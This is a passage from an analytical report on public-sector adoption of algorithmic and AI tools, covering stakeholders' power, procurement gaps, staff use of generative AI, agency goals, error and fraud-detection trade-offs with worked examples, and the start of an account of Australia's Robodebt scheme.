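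| Agency leaders | Progress on the agency's targets | Authority to start or stop a project | Framing, buying, designing |
| In-house analysts, IT staff | Tools that work and fit existing systems | Expertise, sometimes a veto over purchases | Buying, designing |
| Frontline workers, unions | Manageable work and room for judgement | Decisions in individual cases, collective bargaining | Using |
| Vendors, consultants | Sales, and few obligations afterwards | Information about the tool, contract terms | Framing, designing, buying |
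| Auditors, courts | Lawful spending and decisions | Access to records, power to overturn decisions | Contesting |
| People decided about | Correct, prompt and fair decisions | Complaints, appeals, votes | Contesting |

### Politicians, budget offices and agency leaders

Politicians rarely choose a particular tool, though some vote on purchases. In Madan and Ashok's Canadian study, ministers left the choice of tool to officials. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. They found that some city councils have to approve every procurement contract, while in other cities a purchase needs no legislation.

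Even a politician who takes an interest in a tool may not be able to find out how it works. An official told Kawakami and colleagues about an AI tool that rated the condition of a city's roads. A council member noticed that its scores directed investment to some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. The city asked the vendor to explain the scores, but the vendor refused because the information was proprietary. The council could presumably still have stopped paying for the tool.

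Budget offices mostly work through general rules. They set the price above which a purchase requires competitive bidding, and they may want to see savings before they release any money. Cost alone can end a project. Several city employees told Johnson and colleagues that their cities had turned down AI systems as too expensive.

Agency leaders have the most direct power, because they can stop a tool that is ready to use. One of the three agencies in *Studying Up* developed a risk score to help staff screen reports of possible child maltreatment, but never deployed it after a director objected. According to the manager of the development team, the director had been a teenage parent from a minority group, had personal experience of child services, and assumed that the algorithm would not have helped. The manager thought it would have rated the director's family as extremely low risk. We have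 only the manager's account. A survey would have recorded the agency as a non-adopter, but the usual factors, such as budget or data quality, would not have explained why.

Leaders also influence what a tool is for. One researcher told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies choose to predict outcomes that matter to the agencies, such as those the federal government judges them on, rather than outcomes that matter to the people they serve. The researcher had been raising this for years, and coworkers were tired of hearing it.

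### Analysts who know the organisation

Leaders depend on analysts to tell them what the data can support. Gordjahanbeiglou (2024), a doctoral thesis based on 38 interviews in a large European criminal justice organisation, concludes that data scientists' expertise steered the adoption of algorithmic tools there. *Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector through AI-driven Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Mahroof, Weerakkody and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 30 operational managers and analysts in one large public institution, reports tensions between the managers, the analysts who serve the whole organisation, and "hybrid" analysts, who combine technical skill with knowledge of the institution. The hybrid analysts were gaining influence, which suggests that expertise in data may not be enough to shape these decisions.

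For example, a hospital might have a model that predicts which wards will run short of beds. The central analyst can explain the model but doesn't know that one ward closes six beds every August. The ward's manager knows about the closure but can't tell whether the model accounts for it. An analyst who works alongside the manager can check, and can explain what the forecast means for next week's rota. The manager starts to ask this analyst first, and the analyst soon helps decide which forecasts the managers see and which problems seem worth modelling.

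Mahroof and colleagues analyse such shifts with what they call the AI Power Enactment Framework. Its forerunner, in the 2019 paper, combines Hardy's three kinds of power with three ways of using a technology: to carry on as before, to improve existing work, or to change how the work is done. They also draw on their findings to propose an AI Power Matrix, which policymakers can use to evaluate AI projects. If a project turns out to depend on a few hybrid analysts, for example, the agency can put money and training into spreading their skills. The framework's empirical support comes from a single institution, so it still needs testing elsewhere.

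The 2025 article may rest on the same interviews as Mahroof (2019), a doctoral thesis with nearly the same design: 30 interviews with operational managers and analysts in one large National Health Service (NHS) trust, a framework and a matrix. The thesis, however, is about business intelligence, meaning software that turns an organisation's data into reports and forecasts for managers. If the interviews are the same, the article's evidence predates generative AI and concerns older tools, although the basic mechanism would be much the same, since a manager who can't query the data needs someone who can. The finding is also sharper in the thesis. Managers were relying more on analysts in general, but analysts could exercise power only when they added knowledge of the institution to their technical skill.

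Relying on a few people is risky when they can easily leave. In *Voice, value and vision*, an article from MiP, a trade union for health service managers, a deputy chief information officer at a London hospital trust says the NHS loses analysts to private firms that offer "less responsibility but £20,000 more". When a hybrid analyst leaves, a replacement may have the same technical skill but will need time to learn local details, such as which ward closes its beds in August.

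IT staff have a more formal kind of power, which varies by city. Some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied require an IT review before anyone buys software, while others make it advisory. In a city with compulsory AI reviews, a vendor told a technology director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, and the director refused the purchase. Reviewers elsewhere could ask the same questions but couldn't block a sale, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards.

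### Frontline workers and unions

Leaders and developers in *Studying Up* often said they had to "convince" frontline workers that a tool was useful. They attributed the workers' doubts to a lack of technical knowledge, popular media and fear that the tool would replace them. The frontline workers whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had other concerns. One pointed out that a score is only as good as the data, which somebody has to enter consistently. Developers had said that using the tool only meant pushing a button, but for staff who already had too much to do, each extra task added to the strain.

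This worry was well founded. At another agency, a researcher warned that a new tool would mean more data entry for frontline workers. Colleagues suggested filling in the fields automatically, but the development team could not do this because it did not control the system that held them.

Frontline workers usually joined these projects late. Some agencies asked frontline managers whether a model's most heavily weighted variables made sense, and asked workers to try out the finished tool. But the workers wanted a say in what the model should predict and whether they could depart from its score. The trials were also a poor way to find problems. One worker said colleagues had tried the tool without really evaluating it, perhaps because they were short of time, didn't know what feedback the developers wanted or were afraid of insulting them. An agency that hears no complaints during a pilot may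 therefore wrongly conclude that staff are content. The study included only two frontline workers and two of their managers, so it can't establish how common these concerns are, but it shows that some leaders misread them.

Frontline workers have more power once a tool is in use, because they can often overrule its advice. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a strategic decision-maker, such as a politician, who picks the algorithm and its goals, from practical decision-makers, such as caseworkers, who make the final decision in each case. If caseworkers can change any recommendation, the politician has no control over the outcome. Even if they can change only a small share, a politician who ignores this may choose the wrong algorithm.

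Suppose a minister is choosing between two tools that recommend training courses for unemployed people, and caseworkers may overrule one recommendation in ten. (All the figures here are invented.) If caseworkers follow every recommendation, tool X gets 500 people into work and tool Y gets 480. If they overrule it in the most damaging way possible, X gets 400 people into work and Y gets 450. A minister who forgets about the caseworkers will choose X. A cautious minister will compare the worst cases and choose Y. Tschiatschek and colleagues write the cautious rule as

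A* = arg max over A of [ min over π of F(π) ]

Here A is an algorithm, π is a way caseworkers might act when they have it, and F measures how well the results serve the minister's goals. The rule is to choose the algorithm whose worst result is best.

Real caseworkers are unlikely to do the most damage they can. They may well improve on the tool, since they have information about a jobseeker that it lacks, although they may also bring in their own biases. Neither the proof nor the accompanying simulation on a standard dataset can show how caseworkers treat algorithmic advice, which is a separate empirical question. The argument still gives the minister a practical reason to consult caseworkers before choosing, because the right choice depends on what they will do.

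Where the law allows, unions can bargain over changes to the work, which gives frontline staff a way to influence adoption before a tool arrives. Neither of the two US studies was designed to include interviews with union representatives, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

### Vendors and the rules for buying

Most governments buy at least some of their AI, and small ones may have no alternative. Five of the seven cities in Johnson and colleagues' study could not develop AI themselves. This gives vendors influence over governments well before they sign a contract. Sales representatives demonstrate their products, and officials who know little about AI may learn from these demonstrations what problems AI is supposed to solve. One city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the possibility that it would give residents wrong answers. Some cities pay consultants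 for advice on the market, but smaller ones were less likely even to know about free resources and peer networks.

Vendors want to make sales, especially if the contract pays them a share of the savings, and they have little reason to volunteer their tools' weaknesses. Cities reported that vendors refused to say how accurate their tools were for different demographic groups, or whether they would train their models on the city's data. A city can put such requirements in the contract, but an official told Kawakami and colleagues that a vendor who dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. Some vendors are more open. One drone company disclosed the limits of its technology, and the city then avoided using it where it was inaccurate.

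The imbalance is worse where there are few suppliers. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of UK local government, quotes an interviewee who described councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent". It puts the value of Microsoft's contracts since 2018 at over £1 billion, nearly three times that of Palantir, the second-largest supplier. Large companies may also have better access to ministers. Open Rights Group's *Rights vulnerability* (2026) complains that the UK government meets big technology companies while the harder conversation about sovereignty and accountability is not taking place. This is an advocacy group's opinion, but it concerns the framing stage, where influence is hardest to trace.

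Procurement, the process by which governments buy goods and services, is supposed to protect the agency. In a full competition, a US city publishes a request for proposals describing what it needs, and a committee scores the vendors' proposals. In one city, ten employees gave each proposal between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then invited the top three vendors to give demonstrations. The city and the winner then negotiate a contract, which the council may have to approve.

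Johnson and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this process as a check on AI. First, the usual IT criteria of security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems rest on the assumption that software does what its programmers intended, so reviewers don't normally ask whether a model's predictions are valid or whether its training data represent the city's residents. Second, the city has to sign the contract before it can use the system, and once harms came to light, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

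Many tools never go through formal procurement. City staff can buy cheap software with a government purchasing card, without a competition or negotiated terms. A procurement director explained that price thresholds exist to triage risk, on the assumption that expensive projects are the risky ones. That assumption may be reasonable for office furniture, but it works badly for software. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor. Gifts can also avoid the usual checks, as when Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology for free. A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, often without adding any terms of its own.

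An agency can acquire an AI tool without anyone there deciding to adopt it, because vendors add AI features to software the agency already has. These features arrive in updates, sometimes without the vendor telling the customer, and staff in several cities struggled to switch them off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Dropping a product is harder when the whole administration runs on it.

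Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside a formal competition. This is a judgement based on interviews, not a count of purchases, and large cities are overrepresented among the seven cities studied. If it is right, many reforms miss most acquisitions because they apply only to competitions. Cities have begun to add questions and contract terms to their competitions, including a factsheet on which vendors report how they trained and tested a model. A tool bought with a purchasing card doesn't come with this factsheet. Vendors also complete the factsheet themselves, so it could become advertising, which *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) investigates.

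Some cities have closed this gap. One sends anything involving a company, including donations, through central review. Three have set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free tools. One of the three built the review into a purchasing system that every department already used, so staff there were fairly confident they would catch any AI that departments brought in. Where departments buy their own technology, reviewers may not know that a tool exists.

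### Tools that staff take up themselves

Reviewers are even less likely to notice a chatbot that a caseworker opens in a browser. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public employees in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain). It found that 74% had used some form of AI at work, including 11% who had since stopped, and 68% had used generative AI.

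| Region | Respondents | Have used any AI at work | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 999 | 61% | 55% | 36% |
| US | 950 | 74% | 70% | 32% |
| South Africa | 845 | 91% | 84% | Just over 50% |
| EU countries | 568 | 74% | 65% | 19% |

Of the EU respondents, 74% have used AI but only 19% say their organisation has adopted it, so at least 55% have used AI without, as far as they know, their employer having decided to adopt it. In the UK, the figure is at least 25%. Esnaashari and colleagues call this bottom-up adoption, though strictly it is diffusion without adoption. The Joint Research Centre found the same pattern in its interviews with European civil servants.

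The percentages are less reliable than they look. Esnaashari and colleagues conducted the survey in March 2025, so it probably understates current use. But they recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Its users are probably comfortable with technology, which could inflate the figures. The survey was only in English, even in Poland and Italy, and the answers were not weighted to match each country's public workforce. South Africans made up a quarter of the sample and used AI the most. Excluding them lowers the overall share from 74% to about 69%, based on the regional figures. Respondents may also be wrong about what their organisation has adopted. A teacher, for example, may not know what the education department has bought.

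Most of this use has little to do with deciding people's cases. More than 70% of the generative AI users wrote emails with it, and in every profession they used it least for working directly with the public. Between a quarter and a third of respondents in the UK, the EU and the US had used decision-support AI, but that figure is hard to interpret because the definitions printed in the paper are about healthcare, where only 20% of respondents worked. A tax official, for example, might not have known whether a fraud score counted.

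Social welfare and housing, the field closest to the benefit decisions discussed so far, had the lowest use of any profession, at 53% for any AI and 49% for generative AI. The gap between staff use and employer adoption was also narrower in this field in the UK, where 54% had used AI and 43% said their organisation had adopted it. The corresponding EU figures, 40% and 10%, come from only about two dozen people.

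Still, using a chatbot for office work can affect decisions. A social worker who asks one to summarise a family's file may overlook whatever the summary omits, and Johnson and colleagues cite research on government employees using such tools in child welfare cases. If the employer has not provided a tool, staff are probably using a consumer product on consumer terms. Official guidance often doesn't reach them. Only 8% of the UK respondents had heard of the government's framework for generative AI, which had been out for more than a year. A ban would be hard to enforce, and it would remove one way for frontline workers to choose tools that suit their work, a choice the agency-led projects in *Studying Up* rarely offered them.

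### Auditors and courts

Auditors usually review a tool after an agency has bought it. In 2022 a US government watchdog reported that federal agencies had already signed more than 20 contracts, worth over $7 million in total, with companies involved in facial recognition. Cities may not have anyone to do even this later review. An official told Kawakami and colleagues that federal guidance on AI tends to assume roles that many cities don't have, such as an algorithm auditor, who would check tools against standards that do not yet exist.

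Courts can influence a project before it starts, because officials anticipate how a tool's outputs might be used in court. Attorneys had advised some interviewees against building a new decision-making tool because its outputs might become evidence in a lawsuit against the agency. A frontline worker worried about a score meant to help decide when children in care could go home. The worker feared that a parent's attorney might cite a favourable score in court while the caseworkers, who knew about drug use or violence in the home, argued that the family was not ready.

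These concerns could have been a reason to involve lawyers early, as some interviewees wanted, but lawyers tended to become involved late, for example after someone had sued. One agency leader avoided attorneys altogether, saying they considered a tool's risks but never its benefits to families. Leaders who do this avoid an overcautious veto but lose advice that might have prevented a lawsuit.

### Is the claimant a stakeholder?

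Writers on public-sector AI often call ministers, vendors and benefit claimants alike "stakeholders", which can make them sound like participants in the same decision. In the earlier invented example, the woman whose housing benefit claim a risk score sends to an investigator has more at stake than the minister or the vendor, but the least influence over the choice. She may not have been a claimant when the agency decided that its problem was errors in claims rather than slow payments, and she had no place on the committee that scored the vendors. If the model is proprietary, the agency's staff may be unable to tell her why irregular earnings count against her. Her first real opportunity to object comes after the decision, and she can only object to the score if she knows it exists.

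Several officials in *Studying Up* wanted to involve the people affected by algorithmic decisions. Kawakami and colleagues trace their difficulties partly to contracts and law. An agency that can't see inside a vendor's model can explain little at a public meeting, and one whose attorneys worry about creating evidence has a reason to keep discussions internal. Officials' assumptions about the public matter too. One leader had seen people without a technical background sit through meetings they couldn't follow, and doubted that involving them could work. But a claimant doesn't need to understand machine learning to explain why her earnings are irregular, or that a month's delay would make her lose her flat.

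Staff at one agency also faced practical obstacles. They did not know whom to invite, whether they could pay people for their time, or how to hold meetings outside office hours. Such obstacles can be overcome, since another agency already took advice from an external research committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care.

When politicians examine the tool, there is a good argument that the claimant is already represented. She can vote, and elected politicians have to weigh her interests against those of taxpayers and of other claimants, who may get their money sooner if the score works. A few advocates on a committee might not represent her any better. The argument is much weaker when an agency buys the tool below the price threshold, or receives it in a software update, and the council never hears of it.

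Consultation can also be an empty exercise. One developer contrasted "mining people for their opinions" with letting a community help shape a model, and said the agency had no good way to do the second. Garfield Benjamin, of the University of Cambridge, proposes mapping an algorithmic system as a network of social relations that gives priority to the people the system affects most. On this map, the housing benefit claimant would be at the centre, and the agency would have to show which other actors she can influence, and how. All 16 people interviewed for *Studying Up* worked for the agencies, so the interviews don't give the claimant's view. Kawakami and colleagues call for research that includes the communities affected.

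## What agencies want from algorithms

A minister, a caseworker and a claimant may all want a more "efficient" benefits service but mean different things by that word. The minister wants a smaller budget, the caseworker wants less typing, and the claimant wants to be paid sooner. One tool might satisfy all three, but nobody can tell whether it does unless the agency decides beforehand which goals it is pursuing and how to measure them.

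### Seven goals and how to measure them

| Goal | Meaning | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost savings | The agency spends less on the same work | Yearly spending before and after, including the cost of the tool |
| Speed | People get decisions sooner | Median days from application to decision, share of cases past the deadline |
| Accuracy | Decisions fit the law and the facts | Share of a random sample that expert reviewers would change |
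| Consistency | Like cases get like results | How often officials given the same file reach the same result |
| Access | Eligible people get the service | Share of eligible people who receive it, and the effort it takes them |
| Fraud control | Less money goes to people who deceive the agency | Estimated fraud losses, alongside the number of false positives |
| Equal treatment | No group faces more errors, delay or suspicion without good reason | Error rates, waits and investigations compared between groups |

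Saving staff time is easily confused with saving money. In a hypothetical agency, software that saves 20 minutes on each of 30,000 claims a year would free 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs. The agency saves money only if it then employs six fewer people or avoids hiring six more. If the six answer the phones instead, the public may get a better service, but the budget stays the same.

Software can be consistently wrong, and consistent rules can still treat people unequally. A form might ask every family for three months of payslips, for example. *Tackling the Time Tax* (2023), a report by OIRA, the office within OMB that reviews federal agencies' forms, points out that families with irregular wages may find it harder to document their income.

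Access is harder to measure than speed because people who never apply don't appear in the agency's files. OIRA reports that only about half of the women, infants and young children eligible for one federal nutrition programme received it in recent years. One reason is administrative burden, which includes the effort of learning about a programme, the paperwork, and the stress or stigma of applying. Agencies may not record all of this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Administrative Burden* (2025) that OMB's instructions for justifying a form did not tell agencies to discuss learning effort, stress or stigma.

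Fraud control should also be defined narrowly. For GAO, fraud involves wilful misrepresentation, while an improper payment is any payment that should not have been made or was made in the wrong amount. A claimant who misunderstands a question may be overpaid without deceiving anyone, so a tool may recover a lot of money while detecting very little fraud.

### A faster tool that explains less

"Service quality" combines several of these goals with others, such as giving people clear reasons. Suppose a housing benefit agency receives 10,000 claims a year and refuses 2,000 of them. Its caseworkers take 20 days, and their letters name the fact that decided the case, for example that they counted a bonus in March as regular income. The agency then buys a tool that takes five days and makes slightly fewer mistakes, but its letters say only that the claimant does not meet the income conditions.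 (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| | Caseworkers | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a decision | 20 days | 5 days |
| Wrongful refusals a year | 300 | 250 |
| Wrongful refusals corrected after an objection | 180 | 50 |
| Wrongful refusals never corrected | 120 | 200 |

The tool is faster and its first decisions are more accurate, yet it leaves 80 more people a year without money they are owed. A claimant who doesn't know that the agency counted her bonus can't explain that it was a one-off. Managers who track only waiting times and objections could easily miss the problem, because shorter waits and a fall in successful objections from 180 to 50 both look like improvements.

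"Efficiency" is ambiguous too. It compares what a service produces with what goes into it, so it depends on whose time is counted. If the tool saves half an hour of staff time per claim, the agency gains 5,000 hours a year and becomes more efficient. But if each of the 2,000 refused claimants spends three extra hours trying to find out why, they lose 6,000 hours, and the service has become less efficient once their time is included.

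### Duty, service and social values

Public-administration researchers often sort such goals into broader groups of public values. *A Public Values Perspective on the Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Madan and Ashok, 2022) uses three groups that Bannister and Connolly proposed in 2014. Duty values concern an official's responsibility to citizens and politicians, and include honesty, respect for the democratic will and the efficient use of public funds. Service values are responsiveness, effectiveness, efficiency and transparency. Social values include fairness, equality, inclusiveness, respect for citizens and accountability.

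Some of the seven goals fit more than one of the three groups. Saving public money is a duty value, but efficiency is also a service value. Access involves both responsive service and inclusiveness. The uninformative refusal letter does badly on transparency, a service value, and on accountability, a social one. The grouping is mainly useful for noticing when a project's list of goals leaves out a whole kind of value.

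Social values are the most likely to be missing from agencies' goals for AI. Madan and Ashok reviewed 73 publications and found social values "sparsely discussed" as planned outcomes. Researchers mostly treated them as ethical principles, as side benefits, or as something at risk when an agency pursues duty or service values. One side benefit was that automating routine tasks might free managers to work on complex social problems.

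This describes what researchers write about, but the projects themselves look slightly different. For the 2022 chapter, Madan and Ashok coded 30 government AI projects, most of them from an archive of public-sector innovations. They report that 24 mention a service value, eight a social value and seven a duty value. They also cite a review of 85 European projects in which about 27% of the expected benefits concerned social value, almost the same as eight out of 30. So a sizeable minority of projects do plan for social values.

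However, most of the eight projects have a social purpose rather than a plan for treating people equally. One matches refugees with places to settle, another looks for slavery in satellite images, and a third detects counterfeit medicines. The chapter codes concerns about bias and vulnerable groups separately, under an ethical principle of justice, and links only two projects to that principle, one for policing and one for finding fraud in social security payments.

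This pattern makes sense if equal treatment is usually a constraint on a project rather than its purpose. An agency buys a fraud score to find fraud, but it has to treat claimants equally while doing so. That constraint is easy to neglect, especially if managers have targets for money recovered but none for differences between groups.

### Stated goals and revealed goals

An agency's stated goals are the ones its officials give. The US federal inventory of AI uses contains many of these, because OMB asks agencies what problem each use should solve and what benefits they expect. The inventory has no field for the benefits that followed. An agency's revealed goals are the ones we can infer from what it builds, pays for and measures.

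*Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, published in September 2026 by the Beeck Center, a social-impact centre at Georgetown University, infers agencies' goals from how they use AI. It argues that a significant share of federal AI is used to detect fraud, non-compliance and operational risk, while eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits a year, partly because the paperwork is too hard. It says governments should judge AI by whether people get faster approvals, fewer wrongful denials, shorter waits and less burden.

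The essay says that roughly half of recent federal uses are "mission-enabling", a category from the 2024 inventory, instead of counting the tools that look for fraud. But that category covers finance, human resources, buildings, cybersecurity, IT and procurement, according to Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, in *AI in Action* (2025). One of her examples of administrative AI is an assistant that answers questions about contracts, which has little to do with watching the public.

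The newer inventory doesn't settle the question either, because AI Analytics' tally of the 2025 entries has no fraud category. The tally lists 206 uses under service delivery and benefits processing, about 6% of the total, and 285 under law enforcement. A fraud tool could fall under several of the headings or none.

The Beeck Center's main examples are the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, which uses about 250 AI models to help review four to five million claims a day. GAO (2026) largely supports the IRS example. It counted 126 AI uses there in June 2025, and the IRS classed most as serving operational efficiency or tax compliance and fraud detection, though 77 were still in development. But one would expect a tax authority to look for unpaid tax, whereas at the Social Security Administration, which pays benefits, Brookings found that 17 uses,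 or 52%, supported service delivery and benefits processing. Internationally, OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* analysed 200 government uses and found AI most common in public-facing services and internal operations.

An agency's AI is also an incomplete guide to what it values, because the agency may pursue other goals by other means. OIRA describes how the Social Security Administration made its disability reviews easier by shortening the paper form by 20%, letting many people complete the process online and filling in their medical history from existing records. An inventory of AI could miss all of these changes.

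What agencies measure may be better evidence than the number of AI tools. When GAO reviewed 12 federal programmes for people on low incomes, it found that only four collected and reported, or planned to collect and report, information on how far they were reaching the people they were meant for. That supports the Beeck Center's complaint more directly, although the finding dates from before food stamps were renamed.

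The $140 billion figure is uncertain. The essay cites GAO, which attributes the figure to "an estimate cited by OMB". OIRA in turn took it from Matthew Desmond's 2023 book *Poverty, by America*. In PBS's *How a complicated benefits system lets some fall through the safety net*, an employee of the non-profit Code for America put the unclaimed amount at $80 billion a year. *A Safety Net with 100 Percent Participation* (2023) estimated that seven programmes would pay out $447 billion a year instead of $220 billion if they had full funding and everyone eligible took part. Some of that $227 billion gap exists because programmes run out of money, which software cannot fix. The sums are large, but nobody knows how much of the money would reach people if agencies had better tools.

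Fraud control also protects public services, as the Beeck Center accepts, because money lost to fraud can't be spent on them. GAO estimated that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, using data from 2018 to 2022, which includes pandemic relief. Advocates of tighter checks often cite improper payments too. *Tens of Billions Lost Each Year in U.S. Welfare Programs* (Sheffield, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites GAO's total of $186 billion in improper payments for 2025, which includes honest mistakes.

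Fraud control sometimes protects claimants. Martorana describes a tool that helps detect fraudulent changes to the bank details of veterans who receive benefits. Because the tool both looks for fraud and helps eligible people get paid, a simple division between tools that catch people and tools that help them would misclassify it.

Almost any method of finding fraud, including an investigator's hunch, produces some false positives. The Beeck Center therefore goes too far when it says that a system that catches more fraud but also wrongly cuts off eligible people has failed. The agency needs to know how many people each method wrongly cuts off, and how quickly those people get their money back.

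The essay's example of success is Wisconsin's licensing department, which used AI to process occupational licences faster and issued 35% more of them in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period. The essay reports an estimated $54 million in extra wages from people starting work sooner. But it gives no waiting times, and the number of licences could have risen partly because more people applied. By the essay's own standard, the department should report how long applicants waited before and after it adopted AI.

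### True dilemmas and practical ones

Only some tensions between goals can be removed. Madan and Ashok borrow a distinction from Whittlestone and colleagues (2019) between true dilemmas, in which the values themselves conflict, and dilemmas in practice, which arise from limits on technology or resources. An agency may be able to pay for both goals in a practical dilemma, but in a true dilemma someone has to decide which goal matters more.

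The housing benefit letter could be a practical dilemma. If the tool applies fixed rules, a programmer can probably make it print the deciding fact. If it is a complex model, a clear explanation may need better technology or a caseworker's time. We can identify a practical dilemma by asking whether the conflict would disappear if the agency had excellent technology and plenty of money. This test needs care when one of the goals is to save money, because an agency that spends more to remove the conflict has given up that goal.

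Madan and Ashok identify five tensions in public agencies' use of AI, based on the publications they reviewed. They mostly don't say which kind each tension is, and several are a mixture of kinds.

1. Automation versus augmentation is the choice between letting a computer decide and using it to help an official decide. If the worry is that the computer mishandles unusual cases, the conflict is practical, because a better tool might handle them. But an agency can't both stop paying its caseworkers and have them decide every case, so the conflict between payroll savings and human control is a true dilemma.

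2. Nudging versus autonomy sets steering people's behaviour towards a policy goal against leaving them free to choose. A reminder to renew a benefit creates little conflict if the claimant wants to keep it. When the agency wants people to do something they would not otherwise choose, the dilemma is a true one, and better predictions may make it worse by making the steering more effective.

3. Data accessibility versus security and privacy is partly practical. Madan and Ashok themselves attribute the security problem to limited technology and the cost of skilled staff. Privacy is more difficult. An agency can spare a claimant paperwork by reusing records she gave to another agency, which is one of the strategies OIRA recommends for reducing burden. If she objects to the reuse itself, stronger security won't satisfy her.

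4. Predictive accuracy versus discrimination, biases and citizens' rights is also mixed. A model may do badly for a group because the agency has too little data about it, and better data could then improve both accuracy and fairness. But if religion, for example, really did improve a prediction, an agency that refused to use it would have to accept a less accurate model.

5. Predictive accuracy versus transparency and accountability versus gaming the system is a three-way conflict. Some of it is practical, as when a vendor keeps a model secret and a different contract could require disclosure. Accuracy and transparency can even go together: Madan and Ashok cite an experiment in which people using algorithmic advice made more correct decisions when the algorithm was transparent. Transparency and gaming are harder to reconcile, because publishing the exact rule for flagging fraud tells fraudsters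 how to avoid it. How much this matters depends on the rule. A claimant can easily change how she describes her work on a form, but she can't easily change the wages her employer reports to the tax office.

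## Cost savings against quality of service

Many local governments in the United States only partly control their budgets. Levy and colleagues point out that transfers from other levels of government have been falling as a share of local revenue for decades, and that many states limit the taxes a city can raise. Tools that are supposed to do more with less are very attractive to these cities.

The case for buying such a tool rests on four premises, which officials may not spell out:

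1. An automated decision costs less than one made by an official.
2. Automated decisions are no worse than the ones they replace.
3. The staff time that automation frees turns into lower spending or better service.
4. Better targeting does more good than anything else the agency could buy with the money.

The fourth premise matters mainly when a tool picks out people or cases for attention.

### When a cheaper decision costs more

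Suppose an agency decides 500,000 cases a year, and software cuts the cost of a decision from €40 to €4. The agency saves €18 million. However, the software gets an extra 3% of cases wrong, or 15,000 people a year. Each mistake costs the agency €300, mostly for handling the complaint and redoing the decision. It costs the citizen €1,500 in lost time, borrowing and late rent. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

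| € million a year | Agency | Citizens | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper decisions | +18.0 | 0 | +18.0 |
| Extra mistakes | −4.5 | −22.5 | −27.0 |
| Total | +13.5 | −22.5 | −9.0 |

The agency is €13.5 million ahead and society is €9 million behind. To find the break-even point, divide the saving per case by the full cost of a mistake:

break-even extra error rate = 36 / (300 + 1,500) = 2%

If the agency counts only its own costs, the break-even rate is 36/300, or 12%. At rates between 2% and 12%, the agency's accounts show a saving while the public as a whole loses. This can happen even if nobody at the agency is callous, because the citizens' €22.5 million doesn't appear in any budget.

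The agency also pays for a mistake only if someone contests it. If only a third of the 15,000 people object, its bill falls from €4.5 million to €1.5 million, and the project looks even better. A vendor paid a share of the savings, as in a current US Medicare pilot, also has a reason to overlook mistakes.

The result depends on what the €4 and the €1,500 include. The €4 has to include the cost of building and maintaining the software. If that adds €6 million a year, or €12 a case, the break-even rate drops to about 1.3%. The €1,500 should include only losses to society as a whole. If it were benefit money that the agency wrongly kept, it would be a transfer from the citizen to the agency, and only the resulting hardship would count as a loss.

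Officials make mistakes too, so these problems aren't an argument against automation itself. Software that makes fewer mistakes than officials do leaves both the agency and the public better off. But an agency that has never measured its officials' error rate can't know whether the software's is higher.

### Why most flagged claimants can be honest

Fraud detection makes it especially hard to judge whether a tool's decisions are good, because fraud is usually rare. Take 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent, and a tool that catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. (These figures are invented too.)

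| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flagged claims, about 25%, are fraudulent. The tool wrongly flags only a small share of honest claims, but there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one. If 20% of claims were fraudulent, the same tool would produce 16,000 true flags and 4,000 false ones, so 80% of its flags would be right. A vendor that tested its tool on a sample with a lot of fraud could therefore quote a higher share of correct flags than the agency will see in practice.

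Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. This tool classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, but a tool that never flagged anybody would score 98%.

Still, a tool that is right a quarter of the time can be very useful. To find 1,600 frauds by opening files at random, investigators would have to read 80,000 files instead of 6,500. The harm to the 4,900 honest claimants depends on what happens after the flag. Most lose little if an investigator reads the file first. But if the software stops their payments or sends them a bill, they have to prove their innocence, and some who can't will pay. These totals also don't show which groups the false flags affect.

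### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated process known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated how the scheme came about.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, already compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A difference didn't prove an overpayment, so a compliance officer examined the file and could demand information from the employer. The department had reviewed about 20,000 such files for each year. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

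It worked in four steps:

1. A computer compared the income a person had declared with the total that employers had reported for the year.
2. If the two differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, accepted the employers' figure or couldn't explain it, the computer divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
4. Wherever the average was higher than a person could earn without losing benefit, the department treated the benefit as overpaid and demanded the money back, often with a 10% penalty.

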